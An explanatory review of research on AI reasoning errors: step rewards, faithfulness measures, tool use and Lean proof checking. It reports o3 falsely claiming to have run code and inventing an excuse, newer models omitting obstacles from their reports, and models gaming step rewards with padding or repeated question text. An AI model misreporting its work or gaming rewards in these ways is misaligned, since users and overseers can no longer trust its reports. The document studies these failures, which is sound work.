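Wu and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for stating its confidence accurately. When it answered every BeyondAIME problem, it still got more than 60% wrong, and its calculation was no more reliable than that of a model with ordinary training. But it stated higher confidence in the right answer than in the wrong one in 88% of comparisons, so low confidence often signalled an error.

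## Training experiments that reward sound steps

A reward for the final answer, or for accurate confidence in it, ignores how the model got there. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with RLVR on the hardest level of MATH. They show its response to a problem that asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region, and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. An outcome reward gives this response full marks, as it does the integral with two cancelling sign mistakes, but gives nothing to an otherwise sound derivation in which one slip makes the final answer wrong.

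It is unclear how often models reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, and found that such cases were extremely rare. The paper's explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that false steps seldom lead to the right one. But a model that has memorized the answer can still give it after false steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts correct answers with flawed reasoning into six types and links the most serious, the "Miracle Step", to the model recalling the answer instead of deriving it, though the evidence for this link is only a correlation.

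Step rewards give a model more feedback than a single reward at the end. But according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), step rewards are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Yu and colleagues measured two properties of the reasoning, neither of which is correctness. For the first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the reasoning off after k tokens and made the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives to its final answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

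CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution consists of the probability of this answer and the probability of any other. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the first token on, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 10% for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

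The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the text and had GPT-4o-mini follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. A response scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing or false steps can still pass. For example, the argument about the triangle contains false steps, but anyone who follows it will arrive at 4.5.

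They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, the library of problem generators described earlier. RLVR raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. This shows that RLVR does not reliably make reasoning more important or clearer, but not that it usually does the opposite, since each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the MATH problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The false triangle comes from that run, so a model can still invent steps even when both measures have clearly improved.

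One of the tasks asks for the result of a series of operations on a matrix. After ordinary RLVR, a typical response listed the operations (remove the third column, replace every 8 with a 6, and so on) and then gave an answer without writing out any intermediate matrix. Accuracy on this task could rise even as the reasoning was reduced to a list of operations. On the number puzzle Futoshiki, one model replaced all of its reasoning with "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the template in its prompt.

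To test whether such reasoning improved accuracy, Yu and colleagues trained the model again with the same settings but made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is the study's best evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge or on the definition of either measure.

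Their first remedy is to fine-tune the model on worked reasoning before RLVR. For eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero, they had o3-mini write explanations as if for a student, then trained the model on the explanations without the final answers.

| Worked examples before RLVR | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
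| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without worked examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. With 64 examples, the model did carry out the matrix operations. It copied the starting matrix, with rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4, reversed each row to get 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, and then kept the last two columns, which left rows 5 8 and 6 7.

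The other remedy adds the response's CIR or SR to the reward for the answer and needs no worked examples. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, while final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the responses after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

Neither extra reward ensures that the steps are correct. When asked how many ones are in the binary form of 102,202,527, a model trained with the CIR reward wrote out a string with 8 ones and then counted 16, while the correct number is 17. The extra rewards also did not reliably help on tasks that the model could hardly solve.

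These models were small and had at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning. The results seem to depend on model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, most tasks ended with low scores on both measures, while with Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally improved during training. Models that write thousands of reasoning tokens may depend on their reasoning far more.

### Checking each sentence against a source

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tried to reward true steps directly. They first claim that training for reasoning makes models hallucinate more, and support this with three tests of factual questions. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct or truthful answers. The last row shows the model trained with their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO).

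| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 97.3 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 74.6 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 92.3 | 96.4 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 51.6 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.3 | 92.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
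| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 65.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO | 89.5 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 on all three factual tests, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But these released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, and the distilled models learned from R1's written solutions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The 11.6% score on HaluEval-QA is also suspicious, because guessing between the test's two candidate answers would score about 50%. A model that scores so far below chance is probably often failing to give a readable answer. Li and Ng also read 200 responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right, and traced most of the errors to false intermediate steps.

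They propose three causes, all stemming from a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer:

- When right answers are rare, the training signal is erratic. If a response is right with probability p, the variance of the update is proportional to p(1 − p). Relative to the square of the average update, it is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.01.
- To find rare right answers, the model has to keep its output varied, and varied output contains more inventions.
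- A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets zero reward every time, so nothing pushes it away from that answer.

The first and third points are mathematically sound, but they explain why training might fail to remove errors, not why it would increase them. The second comes closer to explaining an increase, but it assumes that the model keeps exploring, and no term in the training objective forces it to.

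FSPO splits the reasoning into sentences. A checking model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is added to the reward for the answer, and GRPO turns the total into an advantage. FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage for some sentences. For example, in a response with an advantage of +1.73, every token in a contradicted sentence gets −1.73. In a response with an advantage of −0.58, every token in a supported sentence gets +0.58. Training can therefore reinforce true sentences even when the answer is wrong.

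The gains in the last row look large for mathematics too, but HHEM-2.1 was not used to check calculations. The training set had 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems, and the reward for the mathematics problems depended only on the final answer. Much of the rise on GSM8K and MATH-500 could therefore come from ordinary RLVR. However, when Li and Ng compared FSPO with plain GRPO on the same mixture, FSPO scored higher on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. It remains unexplained why checking sentences against Wikipedia passages should help with algebra. The benefit for MATH-500 was smaller with 8,000 Wikipedia questions than with 1,000 to 4,000.

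### Two methods named FaithRL

FSPO rewards true sentences even when they are irrelevant. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a step as faithful only if it uses facts that the question requires. Its questions come with documents, but some lack a necessary document, so the right response is "I don't know". Training reinforces only the faithful steps when a response has a positive advantage, and penalizes only the unfaithful steps when the advantage is negative.

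They also changed the reward for the answer. If the untrained model is right on a share x₀ of questions and wrong on a share y₀, the reward is y₀ for a right response, −x₀ for a wrong one and 0 for an unnecessary refusal. With the rates they report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one dataset, 59.2% and 16.3%, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is more than 78% likely to be right. The table gives this model's averages over three datasets. The remaining responses are unnecessary refusals.

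| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with step weighting | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both changes (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |
| FSPO | 66.0% | 18.3% |

Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the new answer reward. Adding the step weights raised right answers by 2.6 points and lowered wrong answers by 1.5 points. Gui and colleagues ran FSPO with its original code and a larger batch size, and it left the model slightly worse than before training. But it reduced wrong answers from 30.4% to 11.8% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and the settings.

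Gui and colleagues then tested the models on mathematics without further training. The FaithRL model got 86.9% of GSM8K right and the GRPO model 72.3%. On MATH-500, the scores were 53.6% and 46.6%. The share of steps that agreed with the reference solutions was about 7 points higher with FaithRL on both tests, though this measure could count a step in a valid alternative solution as unfaithful. They report no score for the untrained model, so part of the gap may be because ordinary training on documents made the GRPO model worse at mathematics.

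*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the name FaithRL for a different method, which trains reasoning models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, 67% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers to questions about news articles agreed with the article, but only 6% of its responses had reasoning with no unsupported sentences. During plain GRPO training, the answers became more faithful to the articles and the reasoning became less faithful. This is more direct evidence against outcome rewards than Li and Ng's comparison of released models, because it follows one model through one training run.

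In Nie and colleagues' method, HHEM-2.1 looks for the first unsupported sentence in a response. The model being trained then writes a new continuation from just before that sentence, and training compares the two versions. If the answer is right, each sentence also gets its own reward. The model soon learned to collect these rewards with sentences that were true but added nothing, so the researchers introduced a penalty for redundancy. In responses with a right answer, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% before training to 7.5% after.

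### Who checks the steps

A step reward can be no more reliable than its checker. Nie and colleagues had students label 200 responses by hand and found that HHEM-2.1 had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%. If those figures refer to unsupported sentences, HHEM-2.1 misses about one in six of them, and about one in seven of the sentences it flags is in fact supported. Training a model against a checker can make such errors worse, as with the fine-tuned judge of final answers in the earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learned step scorers can reward fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. It therefore uses the scores only to rank responses with the same outcome, which gave consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that models trained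 with step rewards were about 10 points more accurate on mathematics than those trained with outcome rewards. However, it ran each training setup only once and tested on 45 problems, so the difference amounts to four or five answers.

Symbolic checkers apply fixed rules instead of a learned judgment. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a step only if it follows formally from what came before. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean during training to mark sound steps and the first failing one. Training with these marks beat training with outcome rewards in most settings, but the models already specialized in writing Lean proofs. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked ordinary 7-billion-parameter models for Lean code alongside their reasoning,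 and little of the code compiled.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to solve logic problems in steps that a prover can check. For each step, the model states a conclusion in formal notation, the rule it used and the earlier statements it relied on, of which there can be at most four. The prover then checks whether the conclusion follows. A right answer earns 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails, while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1. The prover checks only the formal statements, and the model's prose can contain reasoning that they don't capture.

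A sound checker can also test for something slightly different from what the problem requires. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) compared Lean's verdicts with the labels of a logic benchmark. They agreed on 99.0% of the true statements but only 36.6% of the false ones. The benchmark treats anything that doesn't follow from the premises as false, but in Lean's classical logic such a statement may be undecided.

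The table shows which experiments bear on exact calculation.

| Experiment | Training tasks | Checker of steps | Evidence on calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Matrices, bits, puzzles and others | None for correctness | Accuracy and use of the steps |
| Li and Ng | Questions with passages; mathematics | HHEM-2.1, on passages only | Final answers |
| Gui and colleagues | Questions with documents | Llama-3.3-70B | Answers and steps, without training on mathematics |
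| Nie and colleagues | Questions with passages | HHEM-2.1 | None in the main results |
| Chen and colleagues | Logic problems | Formal prover | Derivations in logic, not arithmetic |

The best-documented reductions in invented steps thus concern questions with a supplied text, where a checker can look for a supporting passage. A calculation has no such passage, but a program can check each line against mathematical rules. For example, a model integrating x²e^x might make two sign mistakes that cancel. In the first false line, the integral equals x²e^x plus, rather than minus, the integral of 2xe^x. Differentiating both sides gives x²e^x on the left and x²e^x + 4xe^x on the right, so a computer algebra system would reject the line even though the final formula is correct. None of the experiments in the table trained a model on integrals with this kind of check.

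## Systems in use, with and without tools and proof checkers

Most of the training experiments used small open models. The systems people use are larger, and developers often connect them to a code interpreter, a computer algebra system or a proof checker. These tools change which errors reach the user. For example, a model with an interpreter should rarely get a sum wrong, but it can give the interpreter the wrong problem or report a calculation it never ran.

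### Calculations that never ran

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before the model's release in April 2025. Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) reports that o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code in these tests. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number that it claimed to have tested with a program. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error.

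The false claim that a program tested the number arguably does more harm than the wrong number, because a user who believes it has little reason to check. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including rewards for correct final answers, which may encourage guessing, and o3's inability to see its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had found the number, o3 had no record to consult and may have made up a plausible account instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly made up its explanation about carrying the 1. Transluce was looking for this behavior, so its examples don't show how common it was in ordinary use, and o3 is now an old model.

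Newer models can still fail to report problems. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol says that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A reporting failure like this can make an answer wrong even when the calculation is correct. For example, a model that can't open one of three spreadsheets may add up the other two correctly and present the result as the total.

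### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 500 everyday calculations in areas such as finance, health and physics. The chatbots got between 45% and 63% right. Rounding accounted for about 35% of the errors and wrong arithmetic for about 33%.

The benchmark comes from Omni Calculator, which runs online calculators and stands to gain if people distrust chatbots' arithmetic. Its own calculators supplied the reference answers. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the scores depend a good deal on how rounding errors are treated. If a system gets 55% right and 35% of its errors are rounding errors, accepting those answers would raise its score to about 71%. Whether to accept them depends on the task. A cent's difference in a loan payment rarely matters, but rounding an interest rate too early can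 change the total noticeably. The test also predates the models of late 2026, which can multiply 20-digit numbers.

### Why rates of guessing about facts don't carry over

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, based on a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the set to penalize models for guessing when they could admit ignorance. The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with the arrival of GPT-6 Astra.

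A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses on five of the other ten. Its rate is 50%, and it gives five wrong answers. A model that gets 30 right and guesses on seven of the other 70 has a rate of only 10%, but it gives seven wrong answers.

These rates concern facts and cannot be applied to calculation, where a model can often check its own answer. A model may also be cautious about obscure facts and still multiply by a method that fails without any visible sign. Artificial Analysis distinguishes knowledge from tasks such as coding, where it considers attempts useful even if they might fail. A comparable rate for calculation would need problems with exact answers, a penalty for wrong answers and a record of which answers came with a warning.

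### Writing the whole solution as a program

A developer can also avoid many calculation errors by having the model write a program instead of doing the calculation itself. *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) does this through a prompt, without further training. The model writes one Python script that defines the unknowns, states conditions such as "x is a positive integer", and solves the problem with SymPy. SymPy keeps √2 exact instead of rounding it to 1.414, so rounding errors can't build up. The prompt also tells the model to include assertions, which stop the script if a condition fails, for example if a supposed solution doesn't satisfy the original equation. In an extended version, SymCode+, the model receives any error message and gets two or three chances to repair the script.

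One test problem is to find how many values 2·3·4·5 + 1 can take when parentheses are inserted. There are four: 121, 122, 126 and 144, depending on how many of the factors also multiply the 1. SymCode found all four, while two methods of reasoning in prose gave 1 and 2 as the answer. The arithmetic is easy, but finding every case takes a systematic search, which a program can do reliably.

The table compares the best of three prose methods, before the arrow, with SymCode+, after it.

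| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4% → 91.4% | 68.0% → 80.0% | 51.7% → 65.0% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 88.4% → 93.2% | 24.8% → 38.4% | 11.6% → 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 64.4% → 68.8% | 36.8% → 36.8% | 23.3% → 31.7% |

The gains are largest on the harder tests, but those tests have few problems. AIME has 60 problems over the two years, so GPT-5-nano's gain there is eight problems. For OlympiadBench, the paper describes a set of 674 problems, but all its scores are multiples of 0.8%, which would fit a test of 125 problems. GPT-OSS's 11.6% in prose is surprisingly low for a reasoning model set to high effort. If some of its prose answers were cut off or unreadable, part of the gain would not come from better calculation.

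Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one after another for GPT-5-nano on AIME. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without the repair loop, and to 58.5% without the assertions as well. Replacing SymPy with ordinary numerical Python lowered it to 48.3%, slightly below the best prose method. The first two drops are about two problems each and could be chance. The last is about six problems, which gives some support to the idea that exact symbolic manipulation matters more than simply using code.

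SymCode also changed the kinds of error GPT-5-nano made on AIME. With the best prose method, 41.4% of errors were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misreading the problem and 31.3% from using SymPy incorrectly. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues describe this as a move from opaque errors to transparent ones. That is fair when a script crashes, because the user sees that something went wrong. But a script that solves the wrong problem can run without error and print an answer, which is still a hallucination in the narrow sense.

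Assertions catch such errors only if they test the right thing, and the same model writes them. An assertion that compared the derivative with the original function only at x = 1 would pass for the wrong integral in the first section, with F = 2. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that a script can finish without a failed assertion and still be wrong. They also say the method struggles with proofs by induction or contradiction and other arguments that are hard to express in SymPy.

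### A checker that made things worse

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, got the opposite result with a more elaborate system. A language model, deepseek-chat, split each problem into parts and solved them, a SymPy program checked the results, and the model combined them into a final answer. On 20 problems, this system scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone scored 20 each time.

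Yin traces the failures to what the checker received. Sometimes the model had split the problem wrongly, so SymPy correctly checked the answer to a different problem. At other times the parts were right, but the model changed the result while combining them. Every extra exchange between the model and the checker added another chance for such a mistake. SymPy itself was apparently not at fault, since the checker had passed all 42 of its own test cases, although Yin had designed them.

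Since the plain model had a perfect score, the checker could not improve on it. Yin accepts that the experiment therefore can't show that checking never helps, and that a better implementation might have done less damage. Still, the system lost 16 of 60 answers that the plain model got right, which is a substantial loss. The result also fits the pattern on ASyMOB, where the strongest models did worse when told to use code. SymCode used harder tests, on which its models had more room to improve, and it put each problem into a single script. No experiment has run both designs on the same model and problems, so it is unclear how much each of these differences matters.

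The checker did catch some errors. In one case, the model gave the discriminant of a quadratic as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4, and corrected it after one round of feedback. In another, the checker flagged a final answer that had become the interval from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Yin suggests that checking may be more useful for reporting errors than for raising accuracy, but presents this as a hypothesis because the study didn't measure how often the checker raised false alarms.

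Yin points out that checking the proposed answers doesn't reveal missing ones. One problem asked for which values of a constant a function's maximum on an interval is 3. The correct values were 0 and 2. The system found only 2, and substituting 2 into the condition confirmed it. Similarly, dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0, but putting 2 back into the equation still gives 4 = 4. To detect the missing solution, a program has to solve the problem itself and compare the full set of solutions with the answer, which SymPy can do for many equations.

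An indefinite integral doesn't have this difficulty. On an interval, all antiderivatives of a function differ only by a constant, so one correct antiderivative is enough, and differentiation can fully verify it. The protection a checker gives therefore depends on the type of question as well as on the software.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean, the proof assistant used in the training experiments on sound steps, can also check whole proofs of new theorems. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, with a version in Lean, of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

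The conjecture concerns two ways to combine the entries of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A 10 × 10 table has 3,628,800 products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids listing them. The two proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the time needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains.

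Anthropic's version gives a specific bound. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, any scheme of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n table needs at least

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is some positive constant. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, this would equal n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The power is 2 for n = 256 and 3 for n = 2²⁷, about 134 million. It rises very slowly but never stops, so the bound eventually overtakes n¹⁰, n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. The result doesn't settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can do things that such schemes can't.

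新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts Anthropic's Lean version at 73,000 lines and OpenAI's at 440,000. At that length, even a very small error rate per line would ruin nearly every attempt, but the checker rejects a false step as it occurs, so the model can try again. The checker also catches slips that a reader can easily miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

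### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one its author intended. Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A short Lean version for the natural numbers looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it.

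A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous, because it leaves a statement that is true but too weak. The wrong integral from the first section, e^(Fx)(x² − 2x + 2)/F, is correct when F = 1. If a model added the condition F = 1 to the formal statement, Lean would accept a valid proof that this formula is an antiderivative of x²e^(Fx), but the formula would still be wrong for F = 2.

In that case a reader could find the extra condition in a few seconds. Statements in advanced mathematics are harder to inspect because they may depend on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions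 carefully. A wrong definition would change the theorem's meaning without making the proof fail. Xena considers the proof's success the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a misstated theorem of this kind would probably be false.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover the main result at all. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only an intermediate corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper that comes with Lean code.

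Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in OpenAI's work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October that their models had disproved it, but the theorem OpenAI checked in Lean is weaker than the one it announced. Copies of the AI models that wrote Anthropic's proof compared its Lean version with the printed paper, so they may share the original models' misreadings.

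Checking a long proof can also require a large machine. Xena describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and needing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, although this is a far less likely source of error than a badly chosen statement.

For ordinary calculation, most of these difficulties are small. The claim that one formula is the derivative of another fits on a line, and a user who can read the question can usually read the formal statement too. But a finished proof doesn't show how often the model was wrong. Lean may have rejected thousands of false steps before it accepted the final version, and nothing rejects such steps when a model answers in a chat window without a checker.
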